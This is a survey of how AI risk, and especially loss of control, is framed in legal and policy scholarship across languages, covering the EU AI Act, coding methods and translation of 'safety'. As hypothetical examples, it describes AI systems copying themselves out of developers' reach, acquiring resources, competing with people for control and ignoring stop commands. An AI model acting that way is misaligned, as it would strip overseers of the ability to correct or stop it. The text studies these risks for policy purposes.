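# How AI risk is framed in non-English legal and policy scholarship

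## AI risk, legal scholarship and the idea of a frame

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence will harm people through misuse, system faults or loss of human control. The harms range from a bank's software unfairly refusing a loan to human extinction. Lawyers and policy scholars have written extensively about them in Chinese, Indonesian, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic and other languages, but the people who negotiate on the safety of the most advanced systems read little of this work.

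Legal scholars who agree that AI is dangerous can still disagree about what the danger is and how to respond to it. One may fear biased hiring software and want better audits, while another fears engineered pandemics and wants limits on who can use a model. Researchers in communication and politics use the concept of a frame to describe such differences.

### The parts of a frame

A frame is a way of presenting a problem that selects the harm, its cause, who is responsible and the remedy. This definition adapts one by the communication scholar Robert Entman. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more noticeable to promote a definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgment and a remedy. His example is American news coverage during the cold war, in which journalists presented a foreign civil war as the problem,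 communist rebels as its source, atheistic aggression as the wrong and American support for the other side as the solution. The definition used here replaces moral judgment with responsibility because it is meant for legal texts, and lawyers tend to turn the moral judgment into a question about who must answer for the damage.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to examine photographs of moles, and the system misses a melanoma in a patient with dark skin. The doctor on duty accepts the result without looking at the photograph. A lawyer could present these facts in at least three ways.

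| Frame | Harm | Cause | Responsible party | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product defect | An injury from late treatment | Poor design or testing | The manufacturer | Compensation, recall of the product |
| Discrimination | Worse care for patients with dark skin | Training photographs mostly of light skin | The developer, and the hospital that bought the system | Tests on all groups of patients, claims under equality law |
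| Weak human oversight | A medical decision that no doctor really made | Too little time or training to check results | The hospital and the doctor | A reviewer with the time and authority to overrule the system |

All three accounts can be true at once, and a court might hear all of them in one lawsuit, but they lead to different laws. A parliament that saw only a defective product would amend its liability statute, and the amendment would not require a hospital to give its doctors time to look at photographs.

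Entman therefore gives omissions as much weight as inclusions. By Entman's account, American news before the 1991 Gulf War presented a choice between war now and sanctions now with war probably later. It rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the debate was real but narrowly framed. Legal debates can be narrow in the same way. Two professors may disagree sharply about whether the manufacturer or the hospital should pay for the missed melanoma, while both assume that the remedy is payment after the event.

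Entman recounts the best-known evidence that presentation changes decisions, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the researchers described one programme as saving 200 people, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble with the same average result. When they described the same programme as one under which 400 people would die, 22 percent preferred it. The participants were answering a hypothetical question, and Entman cautions that a frame in a text will not necessarily influence its readers.

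A text need not contain all four parts of a frame. Authors often describe a harm without proposing a remedy, or propose a rule without saying what went wrong. They also differ on whether to name a machine or a person as the cause. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks from earlier publications, records which cause was named for each entry. Authors presented an AI system as the cause in 87 percent of the entries on false or misleading information, and people as the cause in 81 percent of those on fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, cites a warning from the scholars Johnson and Verdicchio that people debating AI risk can mistake the autonomy of machines for that of the humans behind the harm. The difference matters to lawyers because a law can impose duties on a manufacturer or a hospital, but it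 can impose them on a program only if it first grants the program legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties as people and companies do.

### Kinds of harm

Eight headings are enough to sort the harms that legal writers discuss, and a single article can fall under several of them.

- Rights and discrimination: interference with basic freedoms, and unfair treatment of the kind that *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, defines as unequal treatment by AI, often by race or gender.
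- Privacy: the collection, leak or inference of personal information, which can end in identity theft.
- Deception and crime: fraud, fake images and recordings, propaganda.
- Accidents and liability: injury or loss from a system that fails, and the dispute over who pays. Lawyers speak of a liability gap when AI causes damage and existing rules make nobody clearly answerable.
- Work: lost jobs, and closer surveillance of those who keep them.
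- National security: military uses of AI, espionage, attacks on infrastructure, dependence on foreign technology.
- Catastrophic misuse: deliberate use of AI to cause harm on the largest scale, for example with a biological weapon.
- Loss of control: a situation in which people can no longer effectively oversee, correct or stop an AI system.

Catastrophic misuse and loss of control are mainly worries about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can perform many different tasks, like the models behind chatbots. Because the most capable models change over time, an article from 2023 and one from 2026 may use "frontier AI" for very different models.

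Catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on the scale of mass death or the breakdown of a society's basic functions. Existential risk is its extreme case, the possibility of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Writers often conflate the two. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of news coverage, counts both extinction and the collapse of civilisation as existential, although a recoverable collapse would only be catastrophic. Even under that broad definition, existential risks made up about 3.5 percent of the risks in the coverage, compared with 19.2 percent for legal and rights-related risks. A language model classified the risks, and the texts were journalism, so the figures don't indicate what law journals contain.

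Loss of control does not have to be catastrophic either. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, describe a range of concerns that starts with present-day problems and ends with existential ones. At one end of their range of pathways, an AI system rapidly copies itself out of its developers' reach; at the other, people lose their influence little by little. Weak human oversight is a different matter. The doctor in the melanoma case could have looked at the photograph and overruled the system, whereas after a loss of control nobody could. (The words for loss of control in other languages bring difficulties of their own.)

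Other publications classify AI risks differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by an international group of experts, divides them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include loss of control as well as ordinary unreliability, while systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reviews several more schemes, including one that divides the routes to catastrophe into misalignment (AI systems with goals that their makers did not intend), single points of failure and overreliance. "Systemic risk" has a different meaning in EU law.

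### Doctrinal scholarship and its influence

Doctrinal scholarship is legal writing that interprets and organizes existing rules and applies them to new cases. A doctrinal scholar writing about the melanoma case might begin with the national statute on defective products and ask whether it counts software as a "product". The scholar would compare earlier judgments on medical equipment, then conclude either that the statute covers the system or that it leaves a gap for the courts or parliament to fill. Doctrinal scholars work from statutes, judgments and other scholars' interpretations. A policy writer starts from a goal, such as fewer missed cancers, and uses error rates and costs to compare ways to reach it.

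The doctrinal method affects which harms scholars discuss, because they need a rule to interpret. Legal systems have many rules about defective goods and very few about a machine that nobody can switch off. If a doctrinal article does not mention loss of control, the omission is therefore weak evidence that its author thinks the danger is unreal.

Many articles mix the two kinds of writing. Ding Xiaodong (丁晓东, 2024), who teaches law at Renmin University in Beijing, published *人工智能风险的法律规制* ("The legal regulation of AI risk") in a law journal. The article examines how the EU classifies AI risks and ends with advice to Chinese legislators not to simply follow the EU's approach.

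Scholars influence the law in several ways. Some draft legislation. The Brazilian Senate appointed a commission of jurists in 2022 to prepare an AI bill, and groups of Chinese scholars have published drafts of an AI law. Professors also testify before parliamentary committees and advise ministries. They teach the students who later become judges, government lawyers and diplomats, which is probably the slowest form of influence and the hardest to measure. In international law, the Statute of the International Court of Justice formally allows judges to consult the writings of leading scholars, though only as a "subsidiary means" of determining the rules.

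A journal article is still a poor predictor of what a government will do. Legislators rewrite expert drafts or ignore them, and a ministry of industry or defence may have more influence than any law faculty. The state can also influence scholars. Ding's article acknowledges a grant from a major project of China's science ministry. The grant does not mean the ministry chose the conclusions, but where governments fund research by theme, a surge in articles on one harm may reflect what officials already care about.

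### The EU AI Act

Scholars in most of these languages discuss the same foreign statute, the European Union's AI Act. Its best-known feature is its four risk tiers, described on the European Commission's *AI Act* page, which sort AI systems by use. The top tier contains nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet, and systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. High-risk uses, which are lawful under conditions, include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or rates borrowers, and AI in robot-assisted surgery. Al-Maamari (2025), in *Between Innovation and Oversight*, also names health-care diagnostics, which would include the melanoma system. Providers of high-risk systems must control the quality of their data, document the system, make human oversight possible and show that they comply.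 Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with a machine. The tiers add no duties for minimal-risk systems.

Separate rules apply to the most capable general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. These rules address what the Act calls systemic risk. The definition, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page reproduces, requires the risk to be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale to the products and services that others build on the model. Systemic risk is broader than catastrophic risk, since large-scale damage to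 fundamental rights can qualify.

A model falls under these rules if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. According to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes such capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The Commission must adjust the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model has to

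- evaluate it by standardised methods, including adversarial tests, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The words "loss of control" appear in the Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide that the Commission released in July 2025, but not in the definition or Article 55. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies that follow the code must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides how much risk is acceptable but must set the criteria in advance. A company may also decline to sign, as Meta said it would, and show in other ways that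 it complies with the Act.

The EU changed the Act's timetable in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, and its preamble points to late technical standards and late preparations by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now has these main dates:

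| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules; enforcement of the duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems for non-consensual sexual images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring |
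| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, companies are bound by the systemic-risk duties but not yet by the high-risk duties. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission's AI Office can demand information or access to a model, require measures against a risk, fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, and order the withdrawal of a model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Articles from before the amendment give older dates. Al-Maamari, for instance, expected full application by August 2027.

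Because the tiers concern uses and the systemic-risk duties concern models, a writer can borrow the tiers and leave systemic risk out. Al-Maamari, who compares the EU with the United States, the United Kingdom and China, describes the European classification of risk as four tiers and gives diagnostics, biometric identification and critical infrastructure as examples of high risk. A legislator who worked from that description would write rules for hospitals and power grids, and could easily miss a model that helps a novice make a biological weapon, since that ability does not by itself put the model in any tier. Ding criticises both the tiers and the special rules for large models. He recommends regulation by context of use, with claims for damages as the main check on private companies, but also wants the law to regulate AI providers on national security and major public safety. An author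 who rejects the European scheme may therefore make more provision for severe risk than one who copies its tiers.

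## Choosing articles and judging which risks they treat

Al-Maamari's article and Ding's differ over the EU's rules, but two articles can't show which view is common in a literature. To tell a delegation that Indonesian lawyers rarely discuss loss of control, a researcher needs a count made by rules that another person could follow. The researcher sets the question, chooses databases and a period, sorts the journals by standing, draws a sample, and codes each article by assigning it to categories under written rules. A second reader then codes the same articles without seeing the researcher's answers.

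### The question and the pool of articles

Counting articles can answer a question that specifies a language, a kind of writing, a period and a risk. One example is "What share of the articles on AI in Spanish-language law journals from 2023 to 2026 treat loss of control, and what position do they take?" The researcher should write down the question and the rules for including articles before reading any, because seeing the results makes it tempting to adjust the rules. *The AI risk repository* followed a plan registered publicly in April 2024, and it discloses that two grounds for exclusion were added later.

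The choice of database can determine which risks a review finds. International indexes such as Scopus hold far more English journals than Chinese or Indonesian ones, so a review also needs national databases for each language. The Repository team searched Scopus and seven preprint servers with English search terms, and it excluded documents in other languages because it lacked the resources to retrieve and translate them. By March 2025 it had 65 documents. Nine of these had a corresponding author in China, but the team had read all nine in English.

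One of the nine is a framework for testing Chinese chatbots. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026), its eight safety scenarios include insults, crime, mental health and privacy, but not loss of control. This is weak evidence of what Chinese scholars fear, and no evidence of what Chinese lawyers fear, because the framework is technical and classifies the harmful things a chatbot might write.

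The publication period should be the same for every language. Articles written before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 discuss very different systems from later ones, and some may have been published well after that date, since journals can take a year or more to publish what they accept. If Chinese articles from 2018 to 2022 were compared with Brazilian ones from 2023 to 2026, the differences would partly reflect when the articles were published.

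The researcher must also decide whether to include policy journals. Law journals alone better show how lawyers reason and what they teach. Policy journals are closer to what ministries read, and their authors can discuss dangers that no statute covers. Including both is usually best, provided the researcher labels each article by journal type and reports the two groups separately. Otherwise, if one language's sample contains more policy articles, its scholars will seem more worried about catastrophe.

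Journals differ in standing too. In some countries students and junior lecturers must publish to graduate or win promotion, and some journals accept nearly anything for a fee. The fee itself proves little, because many serious open-access journals charge one. Independent peer review and a good place in a national ranking are better signs. (Student editing isn't a reliable warning either: students edit the leading American law reviews.)

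Articles from minor journals show what many future lawyers write and read, so there is a case for keeping them as a separate group. Suppose a search finds 900 articles in minor journals and 100 in leading ones. A random sample of 60 from all 1,000 would include about six from leading journals, too few to generalize about those journals. Sampling 60 from each group would provide enough articles from both.

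### Cited or random articles, abstracts or full texts

Other scholars build on the most-cited articles, which are probably also the most likely to reach legislators. But these articles tend to be older, since citations take time to accumulate, and they can't be used to estimate percentages for the whole literature. A random sample can, though it requires reading many articles of little interest. A sensible plan is to estimate percentages from a random sample, study the arguments in a short list of much-cited articles, and keep the two sets separate.

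Following references from one article to the next is a third way to find material. Of the first 43 documents in the Repository, 21 came from the search, 13 from reference lists and citations, and nine from experts' suggestions. Following references works well for finding as many relevant documents as possible, but not for estimating how common a fear is, because scholars who cite one another often share fears.

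Software that ranks articles by likely relevance can help to assemble the pool, but it has the same drawback for estimating shares. The Repository team screened 7,945 of 17,288 records and left the rest unread because its software rated them unlikely to be relevant. The team already knew of four relevant papers, and the software's first ranking put one of them several thousand places down the list. After the team switched to a different model, that paper appeared within the first two records. Anyone who uses such a tool should test it with articles already known to belong.

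Abstracts are quick to read, and many journals print them in English. They normally give an author's main concern, but a writer on product liability who spends one paragraph on machines that nobody can stop is unlikely to mention it in a 200-word abstract. A researcher who reads only abstracts can therefore report authors' main concerns, but can't conclude that they ignore a risk. If there isn't time to read every article, it helps to read a random subset in full and count how often the abstract omits a risk that the article discusses.

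### Four levels of attention

For each risk, the coder records one of four levels of attention. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Level | What the author does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Never raises the risk | |
| Mentioned | Names the risk without arguing about it | "Some engineers fear that AI will one day escape human control." |
| Argued to be serious | Gives reasons to worry, or builds a proposal on the risk | "Operators may be unable to stop such a system, so the law should require a tested shutdown procedure." |
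| Argued against | Gives reasons to dismiss the risk | "Talk of runaway machines distracts legislators from the software that refuses loans today." |

Counting "argued against" separately from "absent" matters because the two call for different responses from a negotiator. They are easy to confuse, since neither kind of author wants a rule on the risk. Lawyers who have never considered loss of control may accept a clause on it once someone explains the problem. Those who have considered it and found it fanciful already have counterarguments, which their government's delegation may well repeat.

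Suppose that of 60 articles, 40 never mention the risk, four only mention it, two argue that it is serious and 14 argue against it. A researcher who grouped the last 14 with the first 40 would report that 90 percent of the articles are silent on the risk, when a third of them mention it and most of those reject it. A keyword search would lead to the opposite mistake, because it would count all 20 articles that mention the risk as signs of concern.

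When an author quotes a warning in order to rebut it, the coder should record the author's own position. Articles on strong AI, a hypothetical AI with a will or understanding of its own, are harder to classify. An author who argues that machines will never have a will has rejected strong AI but not loss of control, since a program without a will could still copy itself out of its developers' reach. The coder should record strong AI separately, and should mark loss of control as "argued against" only if the author disputes that people could lose control of a system, whether or not it has a will. The written rules should also specify how to classify authors who think the risk is real but remote.

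### The MIT categories and what they miss

The coder needs a list of risks as well. The most developed one comes from the Repository, which by March 2026 contained 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts them into seven domains:

1. discrimination and toxicity
2. privacy and security
3. misinformation
4. malicious actors
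5. human-computer interaction
6. socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

The Repository's domains contain 24 subdomains with published definitions, so two research groups working in different languages could apply the same ones. The Repository also records the cause an author names, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arises before or after release. The Repository team coded authors' words as written and warns that this can mislead. A phrase like "the model generates" makes the machine look like the cause even when the author meant to blame its developers.

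Coders should use the subdomains, because the seventh domain groups AI systems that pursue their own goals with ones that are merely unreliable. Even the subdomains don't quite match a treaty drafter's questions.

| Harm | Nearest MIT subdomains | What the coder should add |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; loss of human agency | Whether people could still stop the system |
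| Catastrophic misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | The scale of the harm, since the subdomain also covers ordinary malware |
| National security | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; competition between developers or states | Dependence on foreign technology |
| Accidents and liability | Lack of capability or robustness; governance failure | Liability gap; legal personality; missing rules |

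The last row matters most for legal writing. In an article about a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian, the author might argue that neither the owner nor the manufacturer has to pay. The crash fits under lack of robustness, but the author's main complaint, the liability gap, has no subdomain. The closest definitions are "governance failure", which refers to rules that fail to keep pace with AI, and "lack of transparency", which includes the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for a system that nobody can explain. A liability gap can exist without either, for instance when everyone understands the fault but the statute doesn't cover software.

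Legal personality also fits poorly. The nearest subdomain is "AI welfare and rights", which covers the treatment of AI systems that might have feelings. Lawyers who propose legal personality for AI often have a more practical aim, such as creating a fund in the system's own name from which victims could claim. Coding their work under welfare would attribute to them a concern for machines that they may not have.

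The MIT team's own work on legal documents shows how badly this can go. Its governance map, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative describes, uses a language model to sort more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar texts by the risks they cover. To choose the model, as CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* explains, the researchers compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. "Governance failure" came out among the most covered risks, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to use that result, because the model did not understand the category well enough. The team also found that the model over-attributed coverage when a text contained governance-related language. Legal articles contain such language on nearly every page, so the same error is likely with them. (Most of the mapped documents are American, so the results don't describe the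 world's laws either.)

A smaller problem is that the Repository paper and website number two subdomains differently. In the 2025 version of the paper, subdomain 4.2 is cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, and 4.3 is fraud. The website reverses these numbers. A coder who records numbers instead of names could therefore classify an article about bioweapons as one about fraud.

### Comparing two readers with Cohen's kappa

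Two readers will disagree about some articles, and their percentage of agreement understates how much this matters when a risk is rare. In the following invented example, two readers code 100 abstracts for loss of control.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Reader A: no | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 94 of the 100 abstracts, but in 93 of those both said "no". Two people who each said "no" at random 96 percent of the time would agree on about 92 of 100.

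Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, *p*ₒ, with the agreement to expect by chance, *p*ₑ. Each reader says yes to 4 percent of the abstracts and no to 96 percent, so the chance that both say yes is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, and the chance that both say no is 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.9216. Together these make *p*ₑ = 0.9232. Then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.94 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.0168 / 0.0768 ≈ 0.22.

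A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If each reader had said yes to half of the abstracts, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 94 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.88.

Of the seven abstracts that at least one reader marked as treating loss of control, the readers agreed on only one. Statisticians disagree about whether kappa understates agreement on rare categories, but these raw counts also show poor agreement. Loss of control appears in 1, 4 or 7 percent of the literature, depending on whose judgments are used.

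Before screening, two members of the Repository team compared their decisions on 23 randomly chosen articles and agreed on 21, or 91 percent. Relevant documents were so rare in the team's search that two people who rejected everything would probably have done at least as well. A single reviewer then extracted each risk and another coded it, which the team names as a possible source of error and bias.

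Researchers should therefore publish all four numbers in the table, not just a percentage. They can also have both readers code extra articles that probably treat the risk, which gives more cases where the readers might disagree, as long as these articles are left out of the estimate of how common the risk is. Of the four levels, "absent", "mentioned" and "argued to be serious" form a scale, but "argued against" doesn't fit on it, so it is clearer to calculate one kappa for whether the article raises the risk and another for the author's position.

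### What a count of zero means

A random sample can miss a risk that the literature does discuss. In a second invented example, a researcher draws 60 articles at random and none mentions loss of control, but about 5 percent of all articles in the literature could still mention it.

If the true share is *p*, each article has a probability of 1 − *p* of not mentioning the risk, and the probability that all 60 are silent is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the share at which such a result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

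(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer, 3/60 or 5 percent. In a literature of 2,000 articles, up to about 100 could still be on loss of control, enough for a lively debate. To lower the limit to 1 percent, the researcher would have to read about 300 articles and find none on loss of control.

The calculation assumes a random draw and readers who never miss a mention. If the readers miss half the articles that treat the risk, the limit roughly doubles to 10 percent. The calculation doesn't apply to a selection of well-known articles, however many the researcher reads.

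### Two studies of AI risk in the news

Two studies from 2025 examine news coverage rather than legal or policy scholarship, but they show what a count across many countries can achieve and where it fails. The same three researchers carried out both. They collected English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 through GDELT, a database of world news, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find and classify the harms.

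*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* covers 27 countries. The researchers started with 1.2 million links and ended with 42,853 articles. They lost most of the rest by keeping only established national outlets, and then through paywalls and missing pages. They used a model to identify harms, which appeared in 16,312 articles. About half of these raised societal risks such as lost jobs or political manipulation, and 7.2 percent raised existential risks. The existential share was about 9 percent in Europe and the Middle East, 6.7 percent in North America and lowest in Africa.

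The sample covers less than its regional labels suggest. "Middle East" means Israel and Turkey, with no Arab country. The sample includes nothing from Latin America or Indonesia, and it has 18,399 articles from the United States but only 549 from China, all in English. The study has little or no evidence for most of the languages that concern a treaty drafter.

Its coding was uneven too. Two of the researchers first classified 1,060 harms by hand and reached 0.97 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does. The model matched their answers less well. It found about 36 of the 38 existential risks but gave the same label to roughly 12 other statements. It agreed on only about five of the 97 statements that the researchers thought described no harm. The published instructions to the model also mistakenly define "existential threats" as unequal access to AI, using the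 wording of a different category. The model seems to have relied on the label rather than this definition, but the existential figures are probably somewhat too high.

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) compared six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, using the seven MIT domains. In a test on 300 harms, the model matched human coding well, averaging 0.90 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones. The table gives the percentage of each country's harm-related articles that raised each of three domains.

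| Country | Articles | Socioeconomic and environmental | Malicious actors | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4 | 31.1 | 20.1 |
| United Kingdom | 2,114 | 36.8 | 38.0 | 18.9 |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9 | 34.6 | 14.8 |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6 | 38.7 | 14.4 |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2 | 35.0 | 21.4 |
| South Africa | 206 | 44.7 | 32.5 | 18.4 |

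The differences between countries were larger than chance would explain in every domain except privacy and security. However, an editor's interests could account for much of what looks like national concern, because the Daily Maverick supplied 72 percent of the South African articles and the Jerusalem Post supplied 71 percent of the Israeli ones. The South African figure of 44.7 percent also comes from only 206 articles, so it has a margin of error of about seven points either way.

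A negotiator can't use the last column to see how often journalists wrote about loss of control, because its domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers other problems too. In the American articles, Allaham and colleagues found that within this domain left-leaning outlets wrote mainly about weak systems, such as a ChatGPT whose safeguards break easily, while right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm and the end of humanity.

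The two studies share their period, news database and model, so they don't confirm each other as independent studies would. The researchers recommend further work in languages other than English. Such work would also need to check that readers in different languages apply the rules in the same way, because a high kappa between two Chinese readers, and another between two Spanish readers, would measure agreement only within each pair. Both pairs should code a common set of articles in translation and settle their differences before they start working separately.

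## Translating safety, security and loss of control

Two coders who follow the same rules in different languages can still count different things, because some main terms have no exact equivalent. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, uses this change as an example. The old and new names are identical when translated word for word into Chinese, because *anquan* (安全) means both safety and security. The same happens with *seguridad* in Spanish and *segurança* in Portuguese.

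### One word for safety and security

Zhao, who teaches cybersecurity at Wuhan University, takes a short version of the English distinction from the computer scientists Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety is about harm that a system does to its surroundings, and security is about harm that the surroundings do to the system. One accident can involve both. For example, the makers of a self-driving car might argue that they have dealt with every hazard on their list, but an attacker could get past the check on software updates and alter how the car perceives the road. This security failure would defeat the safety argument. Zhao warns that if the review documents call both matters *anquan* problems, reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never ask for evidence about the update check.

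Zhao proposes using *anbao* (安保), a word associated with guarding people and premises, to mean "security" in new technical writing. The British government's Chinese translation of the January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* already uses *anquan* and *anbao* for "safety and security". Zhao concedes that existing names are hard to change and would leave official ones alone, such as those of China's Cybersecurity Law and Data Security Law, which both contain *anquan*. For now, a search for *anbao* will miss most Chinese writing on security, but *anquan* is too broad a term to narrow the search.

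The Chinese word *anquan* can mean safety or security, and context often shows which. Where it doesn't, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) uses "safety/security". China's early rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes required *anquan* evaluations meant to stop politically sensitive content and protect citizens' economic and social rights. In July 2024 the Communist Party's leaders called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concluded that they meant large-scale threats to public safety, because the clause calling for this system came after food and drug safety and biosafety, in a passage on public security and disaster relief, while AI-generated content had a separate section. However, an official explainer referred to jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

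Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences by counting which words appeared within 15 words of "safety" or *anquan* in American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. Their association score is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always appear together. The most strongly associated word was "robustness" in the American texts (0.38), "health" in the European ones (0.52) and "stability" in the Chinese ones (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name.

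The study's counts don't support so strong a conclusion. Of the 2,294 stretches of Chinese text that contained *anquan*, only 128, or about 6 percent, also contained the word for stability. "Health" and "safety" are a stock pair in EU law, which would raise their score whatever legislators had in mind. The study also compares *anquan*, which can mean security as well as safety, with the English word "safety" alone. Counting "safety" and "security" together in the English texts would be fairer.

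### What UN translators did

The UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) has official texts in six languages, and its translators handled the three adjectives in the title differently.

| Version | Words in the title | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish draft | seguros, protegidos y fiables | safe or secure, protected, reliable |
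| Spanish, as adopted | seguros y fiables | safe or secure, reliable |
| Chinese | anquan, kekao, zhide xinlai | safe or secure, reliable, trustworthy |
| Arabic | ma'muna, mu'ammana, mawthuqa | safe, secured, trusted |
| Russian | bezopasnykh, zashchishchennykh, nadezhnykh | safe or secure, protected, reliable |

The Spanish draft of the UN General Assembly's resolution, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros, protegidos y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), translated "secure" as *protegidos*. The version adopted ten days later, *Aprovechar las oportunidades de sistemas seguros y fiables de inteligencia artificial* (2024), dropped that word, although the English title stayed the same. The translators may have decided that *seguros* already covered both "safe" and "secure". The Chinese version has three adjectives, but the second means "reliable", so *anquan* must cover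 both safety and security. The resolution also calls for investment in "artificial intelligence systems security", where the Spanish and Chinese texts use *seguridad* and *anquan* for "security". Either phrase could just as well be translated back into English as "AI systems safety".

The dropped word also makes citations harder to find. The Argentine scholar Vercelli cites the adopted resolution under the draft's Spanish title, so a search for the official title would miss that citation.

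Some other languages have separate words for safety and security. Arabic has *salama* for safety and *amn* for security, but the resolution's Arabic title uses neither noun, so a search for *salama* would miss it. The title's words for "safe" and "secured" both come from the same root as *amn*. Indonesian has *keselamatan* for protection from accidents and *keamanan* for protection from crime, war or hacking. But the adjective *aman* covers both, so an Indonesian phrase for "safe AI" can be as ambiguous as a Spanish one. Neither Indonesian nor Portuguese is an official UN language, so lawyers working in those languages have no official translation of the resolution to follow.

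Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) calls English one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. The Indonesian nouns and the Arabic title suggest this is overstated. Even the Russian title separates the two, though by using a word for "protected", as the Spanish draft did.

A General Assembly resolution of this kind doesn't bind states, so the missing word probably did little harm. It could matter more in a treaty, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties every authentic language version normally has equal authority. If a treaty required states to report serious "AI safety incidents" and the Chinese version said *anquan*, China could report stolen data and hacked models and reasonably claim to have complied, while another state expected reports of systems that had resisted shutdown. A clause listing the reportable events would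 avoid the dispute.

### The Tsinghua definition of loss of control

The usual Chinese term for loss of control is *shikong* (失控), an everyday word also used for cars and fires. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), has a bilingual entry for it. The author, Li Qiang, directs the Military Law Institute at China University of Political Science and Law.

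Li finds no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. This is an expert's judgment, not backed by a documented search, and a missing definition doesn't mean that Chinese writers are unconcerned. Li quotes a description of the danger from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a 2025 guidance document, in which AI becomes self-aware, copies itself, acquires outside resources and competes with people for control.

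Li starts from the ordinary meaning of control, which is keeping something within bounds. A reference work on command and control adds the ability to assess a process accurately and correct it. Li defines loss of control as the failure of either, which occurs when an AI system "fails to operate in accordance with human-intended objectives" or when people cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

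The word "or" makes this definition very broad. The hospital system that missed a melanoma would count as out of control because it failed to do what people intended, even though the doctor could have overruled it. Replacing "or" with "and" would make the definition too narrow, because it would exclude a trading program that kept making money for its owners, as intended, but ignored every command to stop.

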